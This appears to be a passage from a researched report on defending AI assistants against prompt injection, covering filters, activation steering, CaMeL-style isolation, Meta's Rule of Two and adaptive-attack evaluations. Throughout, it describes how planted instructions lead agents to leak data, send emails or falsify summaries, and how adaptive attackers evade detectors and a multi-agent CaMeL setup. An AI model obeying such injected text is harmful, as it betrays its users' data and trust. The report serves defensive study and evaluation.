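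Some detectors handle such text much better than others. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared guard models on harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks. Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. But each group had only about 113 prompts, so LLaDA-Guard's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2% or 3%, which would be far too high for the mail service in the example.

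### Keeping only the relevant passages

Phan and colleagues' own defence, MINE, selects the passages most relevant to the user's question, without trying to recognise attacks, and discards the rest before the model reads anything.

MINE splits a document into pieces of at least 50 characters and converts each piece, and the question, into an embedding. It then looks for a group of pieces with the highest score:

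score = −½ log(1 − s²) − 0.4V

- **s** is the similarity between the question's embedding and the average embedding of the group. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
- **V** measures how far the pieces in the group differ from their average.

The first term is 0.51 if s is 0.8 and 0.05 if s is 0.3. Suppose someone asks who designed a building and an attacker has planted a request for a shoe advertisement. Including that request would lower s and raise V, so MINE tends to leave it out. The model receives the best five pieces of a short document or the best 40 of a long one.

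In the test with Llama 3.1 70B, MINE reduced the average attack success rate from 70.5% to 0.55%. Ranking the pieces only by similarity to the question left the rate at 7.6%, so the second term of the score matters. Without an attack, the share of correct answers fell only from 92.51% to 92.22%. In a separate test of tool calls, the attack success rate fell from 96.5% to 2.1%, but the share of correctly formed responses also fell, from 98.8% to 90.2%.

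These results may not carry over to a summary button. A filter can compare the text with the topic of a question like "Who designed this building?", but "Summarise this email" doesn't specify a topic. If the filter kept only five sentences of a long email, the summary could cover only what those sentences said. The false fee in the rowing club's notice is also on the same topic as the real one, so a filter that selects for relevance would be unlikely to remove it.

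### Monitoring and changing the model's activations

A defence can also work inside the model. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Chen and colleagues use the difference they found between instructions and factual text in a model's activations to build a detector called AEGIS. They use 200 examples to find a direction in the activations that separates the two kinds of text:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the average activation for instructions, μ₂ is the average for factual text, and Σ describes how the instruction activations vary. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences that depend on how an instruction is phrased. AEGIS measures the external text's activations along this direction in several layers and combines the results into one decision.

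Chen and colleagues tested AEGIS on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using eight kinds of attack and seven text tasks such as summarising. AEGIS missed at most 0.2% of the attacks. The paper's text gives the false-alarm rate as 0.29%, but its results table gives 2.9%, and only the higher figure fits the reported accuracy of about 98.5%. In the example of a million emails, 2.9% would mean about 29,000 false alarms. Chen and colleagues measured how well AEGIS detects attacks, but did not report how many attacks succeed with and without it.

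AEGIS only monitors activations, whereas *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) changes them. Russinovich compared a model's activations in cases where it followed a planted instruction and in closely matched cases where it didn't. The average difference gives a direction, d. To check that d affects behaviour, Russinovich subtracted it, which made models follow fewer planted instructions, and added it, which made four of the five models follow more. The fifth already followed every planted instruction in the test, so its rate couldn't rise.

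While the model reads the result of a tool call, CounterSteer replaces the activation h of every token in that result, at a few chosen layers, with:

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

The number α sets the strength of the change, and σ adjusts it to the usual spread of the model's activations along d. The rest of the formula restores h to its original length. CounterSteer makes this change to all tool results, hostile or not, so it doesn't rely on a detector that an attacker could fool.

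Russinovich tested it on 180 AgentDojo cases with five open models. Attacks succeeded in 10% to 49% of the cases without CounterSteer and in 0.6% to 7.9% with it. When nobody was attacking, the models still completed 93% to 100% as many tasks as before. Russinovich also ran other defences on one of the models, gpt-oss-20b:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack, compared with no defence |
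|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 42.0% | 92.5% |
| Sandwich | 31.6% | 88.2% |
| Reminder | 27.3% | 88.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 20.5% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% |

CounterSteer's rate is slightly higher here than in the main test because results vary between runs. PIGuard stopped the most attacks but also prevented the assistant from doing much of its ordinary work. When Prompt Guard 2 detected an attack, it deleted the whole message, including the information the user needed, so a summary feature would produce no summary. The last column does not show this drawback, but during attacks the assistant completed 31% of its tasks with Prompt Guard 2 and 55% with no defence.

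CounterSteer has drawbacks that the task figures don't include. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned about text that CounterSteer had altered, its score fell by 10.8 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and by 15.2 points on a test of following detailed instructions. Its arithmetic was unaffected. In its summaries of web pages, most of the changes were in wording, but a manual check also found that facts had been lost.

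The method is also weaker against attacks that change a detail of a legitimate action, such as the recipient of a payment, than against attacks that start a new action. Russinovich counted an attack as successful only if it affected a tool call, so the tests don't show whether CounterSteer would keep a false fee out of a summary. The method doesn't act on the user's own messages, so it offers no protection against instructions in an email that someone pastes into a chat.

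## Can an application be built so that a hijacked model does little damage?

Training and detectors make it less likely that a model will follow an injected instruction, but developers can also prepare for attacks that get past them. Microsoft assumes that some injections against its Copilot products will succeed, and tries to design the surrounding software so that they don't harm customers. It calls a defence probabilistic if it makes an attack less likely to work, and deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model writes.

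OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software limits how much the worker can refund, even when the worker believes the lie.

### Links and images

An app can prevent leaks through web addresses by showing answers as plain text, because it then fetches no images and links can't be clicked. Many users want working links, though, so the large companies have chosen narrower restrictions.

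Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains that Gemini doesn't display images from outside servers, which closes the route that EchoLeak used against Microsoft 365 Copilot. Gemini also checks links with Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites. After fixing a leak through images, Microsoft blocked related routes, such as certain untrusted links. But EchoLeak included a way around Copilot's removal of links, so such rules protect only against the routes their developers have covered.

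ChatGPT loads a link automatically only if the exact address is in an index of public pages, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). The program that compiles the index has no access to users' conversations, so an address in it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If an injected instruction has added the user's phone number to the end of a link, the resulting address is probably not in the index, and ChatGPT has to try another site or show the user a warning. OpenAI gives two reasons why allowing only well-known websites isn't enough. A trusted site can redirect a visitor to an attacker's site, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

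This protects only against a silent leak through the address itself. OpenAI doesn't promise that a page in the index is truthful or free of injected instructions. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that limited leaks would remain possible even with further restrictions, and that OpenAI's developers must remember to use the check in every feature.

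### Asking the user first

An app can also require the user's approval before it acts. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several confirmations for Chrome's browser agent. The agent needs approval before opening a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and before signing in with a saved password, which the model can't read. It is also meant to pause before a purchase or a message. Checking a site against the list is deterministic, but recognising every consequential step on an unfamiliar website depends partly on a model's judgement.

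How well a confirmation works depends on what the user can see. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that reviewing an email is fairly easy on a desktop and much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful reader could miss data hidden in invisible characters. Confirmation is useful even for emails that stay within the company, because an attacker could use one to ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

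People also tire of constant approval requests, and Willison (2025) warns in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that they may start approving all of them. He mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack while jetlagged. Asking a few questions about serious actions therefore protects users better than asking at every step.

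### Giving the assistant less access

A company can limit what a hijacked Microsoft 365 Copilot can reach by labelling sensitive files and preventing Copilot from summarising them. Microsoft also advises developers to give an agent only the permissions it needs for a task and to remove them after use.

Limiting the damage is difficult in a browser, where the user may be signed in to dozens of sites. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but an agent that moves between sites can carry the data across. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* demonstrated this kind of data theft with ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. The conditions for the same theft also existed in three other AI browsers or extensions, provided an injection succeeded.

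Chrome's design limits each task to relevant sites. The agent may read one set of sites, and may read, click and type on another. A separate check, which doesn't see untrusted web pages, decides whether to add a site. An advert from an unrelated site never reaches the model, even if it appears on the page the user sees. Parker says the first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

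Restricting a model's tools can stop attacks, but it can also prevent the model from completing legitimate tasks. AgentDojo includes a defence in which a model selects the tools needed for a task and the software disables the rest. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested this defence on the benchmark's banking tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 4.3% to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. Removing tools also doesn't help if the attacker can misuse one that the task requires. For example, an assistant that can find and move files to tidy a folder could also move private files to a public folder.

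Stored memory needs a similar restriction. A developer can stop the assistant from saving anything it learned from untrusted text, but this wouldn't stop an attack through a "Summarize with AI" button, whose text arrives as the user's own request. If the assistant showed the user the proposed note and asked whether to save it, the user would at least have a chance to notice the attack.

### A mode that turns features off

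ChatGPT users can choose stricter limits. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting for organisations whose staff face unusual risks. OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June, in the Security section of Settings.

Lockdown Mode restricts browsing to stored copies of pages, so ChatGPT doesn't send live requests to outside websites. It also limits or disables Deep Research, Agent Mode, file downloads, images in answers and live connections to other apps. OpenAI says most people don't need it. It suits people who are discussing confidential material and can do without these features for a while. A stored page can still contain an injected instruction, and the setting mainly makes it harder for a model following that instruction to send anything out.

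OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features that connect to the network. The label helps users decide whether to turn a feature on, but it doesn't make the feature safer.

### Separating planning from reading

Even with these controls, the same model still reads the attacker's text and decides what to do next. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting those jobs between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

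Suppose the user asks for a summary of an email. The quarantined model writes the summary, and ordinary software stores it under a name such as "$email-summary-1". The privileged model can use that name to have the software display the summary, without reading the summary itself. An instruction in the email therefore never reaches the model that controls the tools.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues included this among six designs for limiting an agent. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

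| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the details, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which the software combines with the others | Distort the answer about its own document |
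| Two models | The privileged model plans and the quarantined model reads | Distort what the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes the final answer | Affect the steps before the deletion |

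For example, a user might ask an assistant to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and sends the email, a hostile file could make the model send other documents to an attacker. In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each file and can answer only whether that file is an invoice. A hostile file can still cause its own inclusion in the email, but it can't change the recipient or affect how the models classify other files.

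Every design in the table gives up some flexibility. For example, an assistant that fixes its plan in advance can't easily handle a task whose second step depends on what it finds in the first. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is an acceptable tradeoff for an assistant with a defined job, but they doubt that anyone can give reliable guarantees for a general-purpose agent built on current language models.

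### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler test. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these abilities:

- reading untrusted text;
- accessing private data or sensitive systems;
- changing something or communicating with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

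Meta's example is an email assistant, which has all three abilities if it reads messages from strangers, can search the whole inbox and can send replies. A developer could restrict it to messages from trusted senders or keep it away from real private data. The developer could instead let it send emails only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta by counting actions that change something as well as outside communication, so it also covers attacks like the one that opened windows through Gemini. An agent's abilities can change partway through a session. For example, it could research a topic on the open web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening private files. An instruction from the web could still be in its context, but the agent couldn't send the files out.

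Meta acknowledges that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule. A background assistant is meant to work while its user does something else, so frequent approvals would defeat its purpose.

### One request through CaMeL

In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL, which develops the two-model design further. DeepMind had found that in Willison's original version, the quarantined model could supply a false detail, such as an attacker's email address, even when the privileged model's plan was sound.

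DeepMind's example is a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a program in a restricted version of the Python language to fetch the notes, extract the two details, fetch the document and send it.
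2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the notes and attaches labels to them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the document's name and Bob's address. The program can require the address to have the form of an email address, so a paragraph of instructions would not be valid.
4. The interpreter labels both details as coming from the notes, then fetches the document.
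5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the recipient and the document against a security policy.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their restrictions. The policy is also ordinary code, which takes the proposed action and its labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

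Suppose an attacker has inserted an instruction in the notes to give a different address for Bob. The quarantined model might follow it, but the model can't add a step to the program, and the false address is still labelled as coming from the notes. If the policy permits sending only to known contacts, the interpreter stops and can ask the user. With the two-model design alone, the document would have gone to the attacker.

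The labels protect only against actions the policy forbids. If the attacker instead changed the document's name, Bob might receive the wrong file, as long as the policy allowed him to read it.

### What CaMeL costs

DeepMind said that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark while giving strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft, but acknowledged that someone has to write and maintain the security policies. Willison called it the first credible defence against prompt injection that didn't simply add more AI, but was uneasy about asking ordinary users to think about those policies.

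Later tests support CaMeL's security but show a large loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on the whole of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (29.9%) when nobody was attacking and 31.0% during attacks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 of the 97 tasks.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) suggests that strict policies cause much of the loss in task completion. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks (37.5%) with each of the two models tested. The paper's own system, Randori, completed about twice as many, similar to CaMeL without policies. Some ordinary tasks require a data flow that a strict policy forbids. For example, if a user asks an assistant to pay a bill that arrived by email, the account number has to come from the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* uses "endorsement" to deliberately permit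 such a flow, which recovers some tasks but weakens the protection for them.

Both papers present competing systems, and the SecureClaw test used an adapted version of CaMeL, so their figures are not a neutral estimate of what a well-tuned product would lose. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss for a single agent as comparatively modest, and found that the loss from its own extension to CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable. CaMeL is also much slower than prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because a task may involve writing a program, correcting errors and calling the quarantined model several times.

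The protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An injected instruction in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data. The second agent put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's privileged model read the instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

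The researchers switched off CaMeL's data policies for this test, but the underlying fault was that the data had lost its label on the way. Their solution sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and 0.0% with the new solution. The 0.2% figure suggests that few of the benchmark's attacks used this weakness, since the researchers could exploit it with an attack designed for it.

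Some of these ideas have reached products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers using its Agent Framework could label content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. The labels follow the content through tool calls. Chrome has borrowed the idea of isolation by adding a second model that can veto the agent's actions. That model sees a description of each proposed action but no raw web content, so a page can't be used to give it instructions directly. Unlike CaMeL's planner, Chrome's main model still reads the page when it decides what to do, and the second model can misjudge the proposed action.

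### Limits in the operating system

Developers can also enforce limits in the kernel, the core of an operating system. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), the seL4 kernel allowed an agent to call only selected functions. The share of attacks that succeeded on two sets of AgentDojo tasks fell from 48% to 7%. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that compares an agent's use of files, programs and network connections with the user's request. It blocked an average of 74.1% of attacks across four models, while the agents kept at least 96.8% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks.

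An operating system can detect when a program opens a private file or contacts an unfamiliar server, but not when a summary gives the wrong membership fee, because writing a wrong number takes the same operations as writing the right one.

### Why a protected summary can still be false

CaMeL has the same limitation. Suppose a member asks it to summarise the rowing club's notice. The privileged model writes a program to fetch the email, have the quarantined model summarise it and show the result. The quarantined model reads the hidden sentence and writes that the fee is £90. The interpreter labels the summary as coming from the email and displays it to the member, who is allowed to read it. The summary is false even though every part of the system has worked as designed.

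The quarantined model has to read the attacker's text because it is part of what the user wants summarised. Isolation prevents the false sentence from causing a payment or opening another email, but it can't establish which fee is correct. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. An injected calendar entry can rewrite the schedule but can't change the recipient. Meta likewise says that its Rule of Two doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response.

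### Making a summary easier to check

A developer can make false statements easier to notice or limit how far they spread. For example, the app could require the model to support each claim with a quotation and a link to the passage it came from. In the rowing club example, the link for the £90 figure would lead to text that the member couldn't see in the email, which should make them suspicious. The app could also use ordinary code to check that each quotation appears in the visible part of the email.

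Users can't tell from quotations what a summary has left out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a shopping assistant that quotes customer reviews to support each advantage and drawback. A user could confirm that a praised toaster had good reviews, but might not notice that an injected review had made the assistant ignore a better toaster. Reviewers could also learn what the assistant tends to quote and write their reviews to match. Checking every quotation also takes up time that the summary was meant to save.

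An application that answers questions about medicine leaflets could show the relevant passages without a summary. The user can then be sure that every word came from the leaflet. An injected instruction in the user's question could still make the model leave out a warning about side effects.

A fixed output format restricts what a hijacked model can return. An invoice summary might have only one field for the amount and another for the due date, so the model couldn't add a fake security alert or a phishing link. An injected instruction could still make it report £90 instead of £40, since both are valid amounts. For a collection of documents, such as product reviews, the software can have a separate model fill in the fields for each one. A hostile review could then give false information about its own product but couldn't change the assessment of another.

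The app can also warn the user. According to Google, Gemini displays "Some content was excluded for security reasons" when it leaves out suspicious material. This notice appears only when Google's defences have detected a problem.

Little evidence supports these remedies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss quotations and fixed formats in case studies but don't measure how well they work. Google has published the wording of its warnings, but the wording alone doesn't show whether the warnings help people avoid mistakes. The results for CaMeL and the operating-system limits come from tests of unwanted actions, so they don't show whether these remedies work.

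### What users can do

OpenAI advises users to limit an agent's access and give it specific instructions. A request to review all emails and take whatever action is needed leaves more room for an injected instruction than a request to list the meetings mentioned today. OpenAI also advises watching the agent while it works on a sensitive site. ChatGPT Atlas has a Watch Mode for this, which pauses the agent if the user leaves the tab.

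| Precaution | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect apps the task doesn't need, or use logged-out mode | Theft from those accounts and unwanted changes to them | False answers |
| Ask for a specific task | Injected text passing for part of a vague request | Attacks that fit the specific task |
| Check the recipient, amount and content before approving an action | Unintended messages and payments | Data hidden in the approved text |
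| Don't open a link that the assistant marks as unverified | Private data leaving in the address | Harmful text on pages already open |
| Turn on Lockdown Mode for confidential work in ChatGPT | Leaks through live browsing and connected apps | False summaries |
| Read the original before acting on an amount, date or phone number | Mistakes caused by a false summary | False information in the original |

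Reading the original email would not protect someone from a forged invoice thread that was fully visible in it. Before paying a new account, they would need to call the supplier on a number they already had, since the attacker may have written every number in the email.

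## How well do the defences hold against attackers who adapt?

Many of the defences described so far did well against a fixed list of attacks, but someone attacking a real product can open an account, test their text and reword it if it fails. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless we know how hard the testers tried to get past the defence.

### What a success rate measures

A static test runs the same attacks against every defence. This takes little effort and makes defences easy to compare, but a developer may have built a defence with those attacks in mind. In an adaptive test, the attacker learns whether each attempt worked and uses the result to improve the next one.

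Testers also count successful attacks in different ways. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a test in which an attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen. Of the 2,800 attempts, 2 succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 5 against Opus 5. Fable 5.1 did better by that count, but Opus 5 did better by the number of tasks in which any attack succeeded, because all 5 of its failures were in one task and Fable 5.1's were in two. Anthropic treats the difference between 2 and 5 as noise, but with larger numbers the choice of count can change which model looks safer.

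An attacker's success rate also depends on the number of attempts, the environment and the safeguards. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker's success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards switched on. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

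### A contest to hijack an email assistant

Microsoft ran LLMail-Inject, an early public test with adaptive attackers, from December 2024 to February 2025. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* describes a simulated assistant that could read a user's mail and send messages. Participants emailed the user and won a level if the assistant then took a specific action the user hadn't requested. On some levels they also had to get data out of the inbox.

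Each level combined a scenario, one of two models and a defence. The defences were Microsoft's Prompt Shields detector, spotlighting, a classifier run on the model's activations, a second language model used as a judge, and all four combined. Microsoft told participants which defences they faced.

The contest attracted 621 people in 224 teams, who sent in 370,724 entries, an average of about 1,650 per team. The two highest-scoring teams, one of them a single person, each solved 36 levels. Microsoft gave no overall success rate in its announcement. Such a rate would be easy to misread, because even a 1% success rate would mean about 3,700 successful attacks.

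Contest participants couldn't see the assistant's replies, which made their task harder than a real attack. The winner pointed out that a real attacker would test on their own account first. However, participants also had the advantage of knowing exactly which defences were in use, which few companies tell attackers.

Defenders can adapt too. Microsoft built a blocklist covering the first contest's winning entries and paraphrases of them, improved its other defences, and opened a second contest on 13 March 2025.

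### Twelve defences under pressure

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the broadest adaptive test of published defences. It covered twelve defences, and the developers of most of them had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies with little commercial reason to make defences look weak.

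They used automated search, reinforcement learning, methods that work from the model's internal calculations, and people. For each defence they chose the approach they thought most likely to break it. Two of the twelve were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. These are the results for most of the others:

| Defence | What it does | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, sandwich | Mark the data, or repeat the user's task after it | Above 95% |
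| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model in a similar way | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Google's Model Armor | Scan text for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Scans text for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and the sandwich, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

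More than 500 people took part in the human contest. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded 100% of the time. One participant's success counted for the whole group, however many others failed.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, who in some tests could also see the detector's confidence score. The percentages therefore don't predict how well a stranger's first email would work. The table also can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers kept each defence's original test where possible.

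They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Most of the injected text that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web was crude, so a filter that fails this test could still stop much of what is there now. It would fail against an attacker with time to practise getting past it.

### What a cheap attacker can do

Few people who want to fool a stranger's email assistant have a research laboratory's resources. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more limited attacker, which wasn't told which defence it faced and received only the success or failure of each attempt. Over six rounds, a commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used these results to propose new wording.

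The tests used tasks from AgentDojo. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks, but 28.0% of attacks got through after the six rounds. The share of attacks that got through rose from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's detector, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, a model that deletes suspicious passages.

The results depended heavily on the agent behind the filter. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 4.6% of the new attacks got past PIGuard. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time even with no defence, so any filter tested on that model against those attacks would have looked excellent.

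PIGuard let through 28.0% of attacks in this study and 71% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. An attacker with more resources would be expected to do better, but the two studies also used different models, so the gap can't be attributed to resources alone.

Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user left for the documents to specify. Some users specified everything, such as the new address to put on an account. Some named the action but left the details to a file, as in a request to pay a bill. Others left the action itself open, for example by asking the agent to do whatever was on a to-do list. With PIGuard in place, the attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time on the fully specified tasks and 54.2% on the open-ended ones. An earlier version of the paper reported 64% for the open-ended tasks.

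The likely reason is that a to-do list is supposed to contain things to do. A malicious entry doesn't have to look like a command to an AI, so a filter trained to spot such commands has little to detect. AutoDojo's method didn't create this pattern, because fixed attacks with no defence showed a similar one, succeeding 87.5% of the time on open-ended tasks and 63.9% and 43.3% of the time on the other two kinds. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the result supports OpenAI's advice to give an agent specific instructions.

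DRIFT, Progent and ROPE, which limit what the agent may do instead of judging what it reads, held up better. They kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of task. DRIFT reduced ordinary task completion by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini, while Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

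### Fifteen attempts on the leading models

Companies also publish tests of their finished models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, compares the model with rivals on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Gray Swan built it with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in which an injection tries to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending a payment. Its 1,130 attacks came from a public competition and were chosen because they worked on several models.

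If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Opus 5, that gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0%. The last column shows the result for all three models.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if independent and equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
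| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The published figures are lower because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose nine out of ten scenarios can't be broken and each attempt on the tenth succeeds 31% of the time. The average success rate for one attempt is still 3.1%. After 15 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly broken the tenth and none of the others, so the rate levels off at about 10%. Sol's 20.0% lies between that 10% and the 37.6% expected if all scenarios were equally hard.

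Attackers succeeded less often against Opus 5 with 15 attempts than against Sol with one. Anthropic's models ran without extra safeguards, while the others ran as their makers offer them to developers, which may include such safeguards. If anything, this difference would favour Anthropic's rivals.

A bigger limitation is that the benchmark replayed attacks people had written against other models, without adapting them to Opus 5. Fifteen attempts from a fixed list are still a static test, and Anthropic warns in the same document that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security.

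Results also change when the list of attacks does. By September, Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the attack success rate within 15 attempts against the same Opus 5 model rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

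An attack with a very low success rate can still hijack many assistants if it is sent by bulk email. If an injected instruction had a 0.2% chance of working on each recipient's assistant, an attacker who reached a million assistants would hijack about 2,000 of them. In practice the outcomes wouldn't be independent, because the assistants would all receive the same text and many would use the same model, so the attack might work on almost none of them or on a great many.

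### Zero out of 129

The other July result is from Anthropic's own browser test. Professional testers wrote the attacks, and the attacker had 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Anthropic tested each model alone and then with auto mode, which adds a detector that inspects what the model reads and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. These are the results with "thinking" enabled, meaning the model wrote out its reasoning before acting.

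| Model | Attempts that succeeded, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Scenarios broken with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 |

The score of zero is for the model and its safeguards together. Without the safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 scenarios, about one in twelve. They succeeded against Mythos 5 in more than half, yet that model also scored zero with auto mode, so the safeguards can produce a perfect score even when the model is quite easy to fool.

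Even with zero failures in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate might be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations in which people use the product, an attacker might still be able to break as many as 2.3% of those situations within 10 attempts, at 95% confidence. The sample wasn't random, though, because Anthropic selected scenarios in which the model was certain to see the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing.

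Success rates from different tests don't form a trend. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 8.0% in an Anthropic browser test in late 2025, and Opus 4.8 had a rate of 31.5% in the July test. The scenarios and attacks had changed between the two, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic's models became easier to hijack in the first half of 2026. The July test does show a large improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

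### The same model and a better attacker

The September card contains the best evidence of how much the results depend on the attacker. In July, Anthropic tested its models on 40 coding scenarios with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had built and trained on those scenarios against earlier models. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and Anthropic published results for both versions in September.

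| Model, with thinking | Original Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5's failure rate rose from under 3% in the first test to over 90% in the second, on the same 40 scenarios. The detector reduced the rate to 18.21%, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40.

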